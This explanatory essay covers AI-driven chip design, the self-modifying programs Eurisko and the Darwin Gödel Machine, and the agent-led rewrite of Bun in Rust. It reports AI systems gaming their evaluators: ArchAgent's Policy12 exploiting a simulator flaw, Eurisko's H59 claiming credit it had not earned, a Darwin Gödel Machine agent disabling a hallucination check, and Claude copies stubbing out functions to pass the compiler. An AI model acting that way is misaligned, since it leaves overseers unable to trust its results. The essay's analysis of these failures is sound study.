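The 2023 version found that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had left out pre-training, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a copy that had never seen a game. It had also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512 and, for most of the test chips, stopped training too early. The chips used 45 and 12 nm processes, much older than those of Google's TPUs. (The number once referred to the size of the smallest features,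 and a smaller number means a newer process.)

Cheng and colleagues addressed most of these serious objections in the revised version. They started from a pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, used 256 programs to collect experience, and doubled the recommended length of training. They also added 7 nm test chips, including Google's own version of Ariane. On that chip, their AlphaChip runs scored better than Google's published runs, which suggests that they were using the method correctly, but annealing scored better still with a fraction of the computing.

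They also ran three open designs in each of three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the lowest cost in six of these nine tests and AlphaChip in the other three. After routing, though, pre-trained AlphaChip beat annealing on timing in six of the nine. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six tests on the two larger designs.

The 45 nm results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, show how misleading the proxy can be. Lower is better in every column. "Lateness" is the total amount by which signals miss their deadlines within a clock cycle.

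| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire after routing (human = 100) | Total lateness (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.263 | 100 | 322 | none listed |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 128 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 112 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial tool from Cadence | 1.024 | 89 | 356 | 2.6 |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the least lateness. Annealing had the best proxy cost and the most lateness, so a search loop that kept the layout with the lowest proxy cost would have chosen the one with the worst timing. The human layouts of the other two designs at 45 nm also had a higher proxy cost than AlphaChip's but less wire and less lateness.

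In the 2023 study, the correlation between the proxy cost and the final measures was 0.257 for wire length and 0.048 for power, where 1 would be a perfect match. Goldie and colleagues responded that this is weak but positive, and normal for machine learning. They also pointed out that the study covered one 45 nm design and only layouts with a cost below 0.9, and that the weights probably need adjusting for such an old process. That is a fair point about the table too, but it means an engineer has to retune the evaluator for each new process.

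The two sides also disagree about how much other software contributed to AlphaChip's results. Before AlphaChip started, Google used a rough placement from the previous design step to balance the clusters of gates. When the critics replaced this placement with one that put everything in a corner, the results got worse, and they concluded that AlphaChip had depended on the original placement. Goldie and colleagues say the results got worse only because the change broke the clustering step. When they left out the rough placement on a TPU block, wire length fell from 5,176 to 5,133 and timing got slightly worse.

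Goldie and colleagues' best evidence is the chips Google built. By their count, 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, 15 into the v5p and 25 into the next generation, Trillium. In a blind trial in 2020, Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts ranked first most often, followed by those of human experts. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Goldie and colleagues say the software licences forbid a public comparison.

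AlphaChip may well have been the best choice for Google's TPUs in 2020, while methods that need less computing power may do as well or better on other chips. Outsiders can't repeat the trial on TPU blocks because the designs are secret. The broad claim of 2021 has not held up well on the chips they can test.

### A processor from 219 words

AlphaChip arranges a circuit that people have already designed. Design Conductor, a coding agent from a company called Verkor, also designs the circuit. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent turned a 219-word document into the layout of a small processor in 12 hours.

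The processor uses RISC-V, a free set of basic instructions that anyone may build a chip for. The document specified a simple design that handles each instruction in five stages, like an assembly line, and averages at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The target clock speed was 1.6 GHz, and the overall goal was the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test.

The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote the parts of the processor in Verilog, with tests for each part, and checked the complete processor against Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor. The design and Spike ran the same software, and the agent compared the values each wrote to memory and to registers, the small storage locations that hold the numbers in use.

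One of these comparisons failed at the third write. The program had jumped to a new place, but the processor still carried out an instruction it had already fetched from the old one, which put a wrong value in a register. The agent wrote a short Python script to search the recorded signals, found the fault and proposed a repair.

Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. It turned several versions into layouts and used the timing reports to decide what to change. The fastest ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its CoreMark score of 3,261 to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. These are simulated results for ASAP7, a free academic design kit that imitates a 7 nm process but no factory uses.

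Verkor says its autonomous agent is, as far as it knows, the first to take a complete processor from specification to layout. In 2023, Quartz reported that Chinese researchers had designed a RISC-V processor automatically without using an agent. That processor ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel chip from 1991. Verkor also calls its core "Linux-capable", but the tests it describes use smaller programs, such as CoreMark.

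Spike is a strong evaluator because people wrote it independently of the design. But it can only show that the processor is correct on the programs the agent ran, and it doesn't measure speed. Krishna and colleagues found that when they left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. When they included the limit, the agent counted cycles and met it. They concluded that a specification has to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable".

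The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would avoid. Verilog describes circuits that all work at once, but the agent sometimes read it as if it were ordinary software, which runs line by line. In one case it reasoned that deleting lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip. It corrected such errors using the timing reports, which took more computing.

### Did the agent remember the answer?

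RISC-V cores are a standard student project, and many are free to download. Some people in the industry therefore objected that the language models behind Design Conductor had probably seen such cores in training, which would have made the job easier. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) calls this "a specious point", but the most ambitious of the paper's four designs is a partial answer to it.

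This design, VerTQ, is a circuit for TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it has read so far. The agent worked from a request about one page long, written in English, along with the TurboQuant paper and an existing software version. Over about 80 hours it chose a structure, wrote and tested the circuits, and laid them out for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The result has 5,129 arithmetic units and runs at the 125 MHz the user had asked for.

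Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent can't have copied a whole design. It could still have used published designs for the parts, and it had correct answers from the software version to test against. VerTQ also doesn't show how much the earlier processor drew on public cores. A better test would be to ask for a processor with a newly invented instruction set, for which no core exists.

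The newer version also needed less guidance, at least for designs made from scratch. For a change to an existing network switch, the user still wrote several pages specifying the number of adders, the size of each buffer and when each counter should reset. This is close to Parnas's point that writing a detailed enough specification is already programming.

Checking the design still took the most work. The agent found a serious error in its own circuit for exponentials. It also had to trace many small differences between the circuit and the software version, most of which were harmless rounding. Verkor had few servers for simulation, so the full test, with all 36 layers of a language model, covered a context of only 64 tokens (word fragments). Krishna and colleagues would have liked about 32,000, and they say human review is now "the major bottleneck". Checking matters more for chips than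 for software because nobody can patch a finished chip, and they say a set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip, costs over $30 million for the newest process.

### ArchAgent and the writes that vanished

Verkor's first processor followed a textbook pattern. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) built *ArchAgent* on AlphaEvolve to look for mechanisms that may not be in any textbook. They used it to improve the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps data it may soon need again.

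When the cache is full, a rule called a replacement policy determines what to discard. The usual baseline discards whatever has gone unused the longest. Mockingjay, the best published policy on the usual tests since 2022, predicts when the processor will next need each item and discards the one with the latest predicted use. ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code and rewrote it. Its evaluator was ChampSim, a simulator that replays recorded programs and measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

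One of ArchAgent's additions, called "Hawks and Doves", counts the times the processor has used each item, up to three, and subtracts a bonus for each use from the item's predicted wait. Suppose the bonus is 2. Item A has a predicted wait of 12 and three uses, so its adjusted wait is 6. Item B has a predicted wait of 8 and no uses, so it stays at 8. Mockingjay would discard A, but the new policy discards B.

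After 18 days, ArchAgent had a policy that made 19 programs from the SPEC 2006 test suite run 8.0% faster than with the baseline. Mockingjay made them run 7.0% faster, so the new policy was a 0.9% improvement over Mockingjay. Researchers have worked on these programs for years and usually report gains of only 1 to 3%. ArchAgent's developers estimate that it made its gains three to five times faster than the people who developed the earlier policies.

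The gain was larger on recordings from Google's data centres, which researchers had studied less. There Mockingjay was 9.5% slower than the baseline when the processor also fetched data in advance, and the best existing policy, an older one called SHiP, was 2.9% faster. In two days ArchAgent produced a policy 8.2% faster than the baseline, 5.3 percentage points ahead of SHiP. It did so by discarding most of Mockingjay and arriving at a policy close to SHiP that learns sooner which data to keep.

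An earlier candidate, Policy12, exploited a flaw in the evaluator to appear 3 to 4% better than Mockingjay and better than any of the SPEC policies. A policy may try to send new data straight to main memory without storing it in the cache. ChampSim didn't support this at the last level of cache, and compiling the simulator to run fast removed the only check against it. Any write that skipped the cache was lost. Policy12 therefore kept more useful data in the cache and avoided the time a real computer would spend writing to memory.

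On a real computer, this would corrupt the program's data. ChampSim couldn't detect the damage because it replays a record of memory accesses without computing the program's results. The 3 to 4% gain didn't look absurd either, because it was only a little above what people in this field normally report. Gupta and colleagues say that such simulators date from a time when only people acting in good faith used them.

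People therefore still had a good deal to check. Gupta and colleagues told the language model to use no more than 48 KB of storage and to "adhere to it honestly", but it sometimes ignored its instructions. They penalised long programs automatically, but had to check by hand how much storage a policy used and whether it could be built. To find out why the SPEC policy worked, they switched its features on one at a time. Two of them, including Hawks and Doves, accounted for most of the gain. They also ran the final policies for longer than during the search (a billion instructions for SPEC, up from at most 100 million), but on the same programs. The gains lasted over the longer run, but this doesn't show that the policies would help with other programs.

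### A harder test for version 2

The second version, *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026), had a proper held-out test. The test followed the rules of a contest for prefetchers, circuits that predict what data a processor will need and fetch it early. The contest supplies one set of recorded programs for development and ranks entries on another.

Evolving prefetchers for all three levels of cache at once worked poorly, so the researchers had ArchAgent improve one level at a time, then all three together. The search took up to two months and went through more than 12,000 candidates in its first stage. On the held-out set, the final design was 3.8% faster than the contest's baseline and 0.3% ahead of the human-designed winner, BertiGO. It did best on a single core with limited memory bandwidth, where it gained 4.6%, compared with BertiGO's 2.6%. With several cores it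 trailed BertiGO by about 1.5%, because simulating them is so slow that the researchers had left them until the last stage.

The 0.3% lead is narrow, and the comparison took place after the contest. Gonzalez and colleagues started with the cache level that the human entries had already shown to matter most. They describe the design as a good combination of known ideas with "limited novelty".

Version 2 also moved the storage check into the search loop. Each prefetcher has a function that returns its storage use in bytes, and the loop rejects any prefetcher over the limit. But the language model updates that function whenever it changes the design, so a candidate could in principle pass by reporting too small a number. The prompt includes a warning that false reports will be rejected. Gonzalez and colleagues used other language models to examine the changes and checked the final design by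 hand themselves.

### Frostbite and its held-out workloads

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, applies AI to earlier stages of chip design. In August 2026 it presented Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI produced the circuits, tests and supporting software in under two weeks. For Frostbite, which followed in November, the company says agents also chose the architecture, including the instruction set.

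Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation from 1990. Each program is a network of nodes, and the chip computes by replacing pairs of connected nodes with new ones. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can work on many of them at once, in any order, and get the same answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* gives the example of placing five queens on a 5×5 board so that none attacks another. Solving it takes 3,183 small operations, of which no more than 262 must follow one after another. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average of about 12 that the chip could do at the same time.

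The company says the agents started with "zero architectural priors", meaning no ideas about what a processor should look like. But people had already chosen the workloads the chip had to run well. The agents read papers, built models in Python and settled on one concept. They then wrote a specification in the company's own language, which translates into Lean so that a computer can check it, and used the specification to make a fast software model of the chip.

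The model ran about 200 times faster than a simulation of the circuits, but its power estimates were at first wrong by almost 250% in the worst case. An automatic loop adjusted the model until it matched the circuit design to within 5%. Agents then proposed improvements, and each proposal went through the specification check, the fast model, the circuit design and a power measurement. The agents tried 58 ideas and kept 37.

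The headline result is that Frostbite does 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core of similar size. This is an average over 25 workloads. The agents had used ten of them to tune the design, and on those the figure was 6.02. On the 15 they had not used it was 3.83. The averages are geometric, which means that one multiplies the ratios and takes a root, and they fit together:

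(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

The 3.83 figure is the better guide for anyone who wants to run a new program. Architect Labs deserves credit for publishing it alongside the more favorable one.

The other 15 workloads may have suited the design less from the beginning, so the drop from 6.02 to 3.83 does not by itself measure how far the agents fitted the design to the ten workloads. Results in the group of 15 range from 1.15 for a recursive Fibonacci program to 23.12 for a filter common in image recognition, the worst and best of all 25. Without the image filter, the other 14 average about 3.4. The company could run the design as it was before tuning on both groups to check whether the gap already existed or tuning caused it.

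A held-out test also can't reveal a fault in the evaluator. If Gupta and colleagues had tried Policy12 on new programs, its writes would have vanished there too. Frostbite's tuning and held-out results both depend on the same simulated 7 nm design, and nobody has made the chip. Wrong power figures in the simulation would distort both sets of results.

Tom's Hardware reports that the company won't name the comparison core, for legal reasons. That core handles at most two instructions at a time, in order, whereas faster processors reorder instructions to find work they can do in parallel. Frostbite's design is meant to make this reordering unnecessary, so those faster processors would be a more revealing comparison. The company plans to test against them, and to release the circuit design and instruction set so that others can run their own tests.

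### What moved to the machine, and what stayed

AlphaChip chose where to place the macros in a circuit that engineers had designed. Verkor's agent wrote the circuit description. ArchAgent invented rules for circuits, but people had already fixed where those circuits sat in the processor. Architect Labs' agents chose how the whole processor would compute. At each stage, people decided less about the design in advance.

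Some of the evaluation also moved from people to AI. Google's engineers wrote AlphaChip's cost function themselves, but Design Conductor wrote most of its own tests, and agents at Architect Labs built the model that scored their ideas. A reference that the machine did not write, such as Spike or the contest's held-out programs, therefore matters more. An essay published by SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, argues that the field no longer lacks ideas but now lacks the capacity to evaluate them. The vanishing writes and the queue for human review at Verkor both support this.

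People still chose what each chip was for and which workloads mattered. *What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of the online textbook MLSysBook, gives human architects the job of deciding which requirements are fixed, which ones the tool may change, and when the evidence is good enough to commit. It gives the example of a quick estimate of average power, which does not show that a chip will stay cool under a sustained load.

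AlphaChip's layouts are the only designs described here that are known to have been used in manufactured chips. Google published AlphaChip's code, and the chipmaker MediaTek says it has extended the method for its own products. Adoption inside Google was slow. Goldie and colleagues recall that even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements, it took a long time to win the trust of the TPU engineers, who would have been responsible for a bad chip.

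## Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs that rewrite their own methods

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but not its own way of searching. Two programs, built about forty years apart, also rewrote their own methods of making improvements. Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko at Stanford University and used it in 1981 to design a fleet of imaginary spaceships. In 2025, researchers in Canada and Japan introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

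### Rules that alter other rules

Lenat's first discovery program, AM, appeared in 1976. It had 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for altering mathematical concepts and judging which results were interesting. According to the journalist George Johnson, it rediscovered arithmetic and some theorems in elementary number theory. But it couldn't invent heuristics for the new subjects it reached, which Lenat thought was why it ran out of discoveries. He designed Eurisko to look for heuristics as well as concepts.

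In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explains that the program stored each concept as a "unit", a list of labelled slots that the program could read and edit. One slot, Worth, held a number from 0 to 1,000. The unit for an energy gun, for example, began with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns.

Heuristics were units too, so one heuristic could rate, alter or delete another. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko used a second heuristic to try making it more general. It copied H12 and changed "and" to "or" in one of the copy's conditions. Eurisko then considered the copy much more often than the original, but the copy applied no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. Most of them were too sweeping, so the program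 followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. One that survived was a rule against ever replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

### The Traveller tournaments

Traveller is a science-fiction game. In its fleet tournament, each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for the differences that had decided it. It turned these into design rules, which guided later alterations. One rule was that the right choice was nearly always near an extreme but not at it.

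The final fleet had 96 ships, out of a maximum of 100. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle the enemy had about 20 large ships, and the first exchange sank about 15 of the fleet's ships and five of the enemy's. After two exchanges the fleet had 70 ships left and the enemy had 11. After four, the fleet had 46 and the enemy had one.

Eurisko also found a use for a tiny ship with negligible weapons. In one simulation, the only survivor of a losing fleet was a lifeboat that nothing could hit. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if his own fleet were losing, he could leave such a ship in the line, withdraw the others for repairs and start the battle again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

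Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before it won that tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, including the one on repairs, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with fast ships that had no armour.

Lenat admits that the program found loopholes in the rules and little that would help a real navy. Under those rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. ArchAgent's Policy12 was useless on real computers because of the loophole it exploited. But Eurisko only had to win under the tournament's rules, so exploiting them was fair.

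The program used 1,300 hours of computing on the fleets. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win "60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some when the program had not and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. The split is only his impression, and he doesn't report a run without his morning edits, which would have been a better guide.

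### The rule that claimed other rules' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. They watched it run and found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat solved the problem by adding a small body of code that the rest of the program could not change.

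Another heuristic rated all machine-written heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion. It was one of the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem.

Lenat also stored Eurisko's control procedure, which chose what to work on next, as editable units, hoping that the program would improve it. He reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

### Why the discoveries dried up

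Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attribute the programs' success to a close fit between the concepts and the language that expressed them. AM wrote its mathematical concepts in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematics. It defined a "set of sets" with a two-line program that checked whether something was a set and whether all its members were sets. If AM changed "set" to "list" in those two lines, it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happened to mean something in mathematics.

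This luck ended as the definitions grew to half a page, because a small change to a long program usually breaks it. Heuristics were harder to alter successfully from the start. Many had a condition or an action more than a page long, and for years nearly all the altered versions were useless. Lenat gradually split them into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Altered heuristics then began to make sense.

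However, new subjects needed new kinds of slot, roughly one for every seven heuristics that Eurisko found. The program could sometimes define these itself, but only slowly. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 as interesting. Eleven of those were useful heuristics and seven were new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the subject. Lenat later moved on to Cyc, a long project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

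The diagnosis is plausible, but nobody had properly tested it. Lenat called his argument "admittedly circular", since he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success as a program but a "methodological failure", because no follow-up studies had looked for the causes of its results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that the program performed impressively but its techniques were obscure. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared, though he gave Lenat credit for trying to explain why. Few AI researchers of the time revisited their old programs.

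### A coding agent that edits itself

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change was beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model that never changes. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can change a file only by replacing all of it.

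In each round, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from an archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and a record of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The best agents try another 140 on the main benchmark. Every new agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

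The choice of parent depends on two numbers. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few working children. Suppose the archive contains only two agents. Agent A has solved 50% of its tasks and has three working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Agent B has solved 40% and has none, so its weight is 0.269 × 1 = 0.269. The software picks B about 68% of the time, although A has the better score. No agent's chance ever falls to zero, unless it has a perfect score and nothing left to fix.

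### What self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix problems in real Python projects, while Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. The researchers also tried three simpler versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
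| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose designer never changed still improved from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench, almost two thirds of the full system's gain. Ordinary search therefore explains much of the improvement. The archive of earlier versions mattered more than self-modification, because without it one bad change spoiled every later version. The path to the best SWE-bench agent twice went through a version that scored worse than its parent.

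The most direct evidence that the agents got better at modifying agents is that 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made all the changes. The evidence from Polyglot is less direct, because one language model modified the agents and another solved the test tasks.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the budgets weren't equal. Part of the difference in cost is probably because fewer of their agents scored well enough to get the longer tests. Zhang and colleagues also ran the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

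Those Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks that the search had used. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2% for the first agent. That is still a large gain, but well short of the 38% on those 50 tasks. The search had picked the highest of many noisy scores, and such a score tends to drop on a new test.

A programmer might have made many of the same improvements. The agents learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a language model choose the best one. These changes also helped on new tests, though unevenly. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the Polyglot agent the same newer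 model, its Polyglot score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. They count this small gain as evidence that the improvements carry over, which seems generous.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released this selection of tasks, reported that leading models had seen some of them in training. Its audit of 138 tasks that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmarks, rated it "Flawed" that September. The first agent and the best one faced the same faulty tests, so the faults don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%. Prior exposure is a bigger worry, since better tools could help a model write out a fix it partly remembers. Zhang and colleagues already thought SWE-bench was probably in the training data, so the agent's result on the less familiar Polyglot is more valuable.

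### Judging an agent by its descendants

A coding agent that performs well may still produce weak descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues at KAUST in Saudi Arabia introduced in late 2025, therefore chooses parents by how well their descendants have performed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems (2026)* traces the name to Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants.

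*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how the software chooses which agent to expand. The software pools the successes and failures of each agent's clade and represents the likely success rate as a probability distribution, which is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. It then draws a random number from each distribution and expands the agent with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, allows little-tested agents to be chosen occasionally.

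Suppose agents C and D each have three working children, and every agent has tried 60 tasks. C solved 30 and its children together solved 60, for a total of 90 out of 240. D solved only 24, but its children solved 96, for a total of 120 out of 240. Choosing between the two, the Darwin Gödel Machine would pick C about 65% of the time, because C's own score is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would nearly always pick D.

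Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of a clade would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, the software has to estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced.

Other successors changed something besides the choice of parents. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine but questions its central assumption, that an agent which gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. This may hold for a coding agent, because improving itself is a coding task, but there is no obvious reason for it to hold for an agent that learns to do something else. *Hyperagents* also points out that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents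 could not edit it. The new system puts that procedure into the same editable program as the agent.

### What the programs could not change

Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents can't alter the benchmark, the language models, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly separates the agents' code and the stored variants from the models and test results. The language model limits what any agent can do, but it also solves much of Lenat's problem. Its edits draw on a great deal of human code, so about half of the new agents still work, without anyone having to cut the program into three-line slots.

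H59 had shown what can happen when a program can affect its own scoring. Something similar happened in 2025, when Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in which a language model presents false statements as fact. One agent raised its score by disabling the check meant to catch hallucinations.

The main experiment also had a possible leak. The o1 model received the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, so its proposals could have revealed the answers. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

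Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to let agents edit the archive and change how parents are chosen. An agent with that power could favour its own descendants without being any better at coding, much as H59 raised its Worth without discovering anything. They also suggest an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Lenat had built a simple version of this by 1982. Such protection prevents tampering, but it doesn't make the score a good one, just as Eurisko's crews of 101 exploited the game's rules without changing them.

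### Who decided what

| | Eurisko's fleets | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who stated the problem? | The tournament's organisers, in their rules | Zhang and colleagues, who wanted a better coding agent |
| Who wrote the evaluator? | Lenat, who turned the rules into simulated battles | The makers of the two benchmarks |
| What produced the candidates? | Heuristics, some from Lenat and some from Eurisko | The agents, following proposals from o1 |
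| Who kept or dropped them? | The battles, and Lenat each morning | An automatic check that they could edit code, then the rule for choosing parents |

Other Traveller players could easily have copied the fleet, because a magazine for the game printed its complete design. But the organisers' new rules made most of its unusual features useless before the next tournament. Eurisko's more general heuristics, such as the one about near extremes, still worked and shaped the 1982 fleet.

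Zhang and colleagues made their code public but did not use the evolved agents on real software. The method has spread further than the agents because other researchers have kept the archive and rewritten the rules around it.

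## The rewriting of Bun by coding agents

In May 2026, one engineer used up to 64 copies of a coding agent at once to rewrite Bun, a program with more than 22 million downloads a month. The rewrite took 11 days.

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a web browser. It also installs code packages, runs tests and prepares code for websites. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in a language called Zig. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. He also wrote the main account of the rewrite, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). In it, he discloses his tie to Anthropic and says that he did much of the work with Claude Fable 5, a model the company had not yet released.

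Sumner wanted to change languages because of Bun's memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to write the code that releases each piece of memory. If she forgets, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if she releases it twice or too early, the program may crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought translating them by hand would take three engineers a year, during which nobody could fix bugs or add features. He had planned to stay with Zig under stricter coding rules, but first he gave himself a week to see whether the new model could do the translation.

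### Sixty-four copies of Claude

Sumner used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He set up about 50 workflows, in each of which many copies of the model did one kind of task and other copies reviewed their work. When something went wrong, he usually changed the workflow's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
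2. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. One copy wrote the Rust version of a file, two looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
4. They got Bun to start, then to run its basic commands, and then to pass its tests on one machine.
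5. They fixed the remaining failures on six combinations of operating system and processor.

At first, the copies of Claude shared a folder, and some ran commands that set aside or threw away the others' work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the job. This gamed the evaluator, which at that stage was the compiler. Long comments defending the workarounds made Sumner suspicious. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

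The reviewers saw only the code change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case the new code compiled without errors and set a connection to be closed by a library a moment later, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again.

Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change, which added 1,009,272 lines. The work had cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

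### The old program as evaluator

Rich and Waters showed with their octal numbers that a page of English leaves many questions open. Sumner avoided most such questions by using the old program as his specification. The Rust version had to do whatever the Zig version did, and anyone unsure what that was could run the old program or read its code. He kept the same architecture and translated file by file, so that a reviewer could compare each new file with its original.

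Bun's test suite served as an evaluator by checking the new version against this specification. The tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux they made about 1.39 million checks, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the new version pass. Users of AlphaEvolve can spend months working out what to reward, but Bun's developers had already built their tests for everyday use and made nearly all the design decisions. That is why translating a well-tested program suits automatic programming better than almost any other large task.

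The evaluator still had gaps, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check, but Rust's nearest equivalent, debug_assert!, is removed from the released version along with any code inside it. One such check added a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page while its developer edits it. In the released version the file was never added, which broke live updating for some projects. Reviewers comparing the two files side by side could easily miss this. Elsewhere, the agents left a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. That cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects had more than that.

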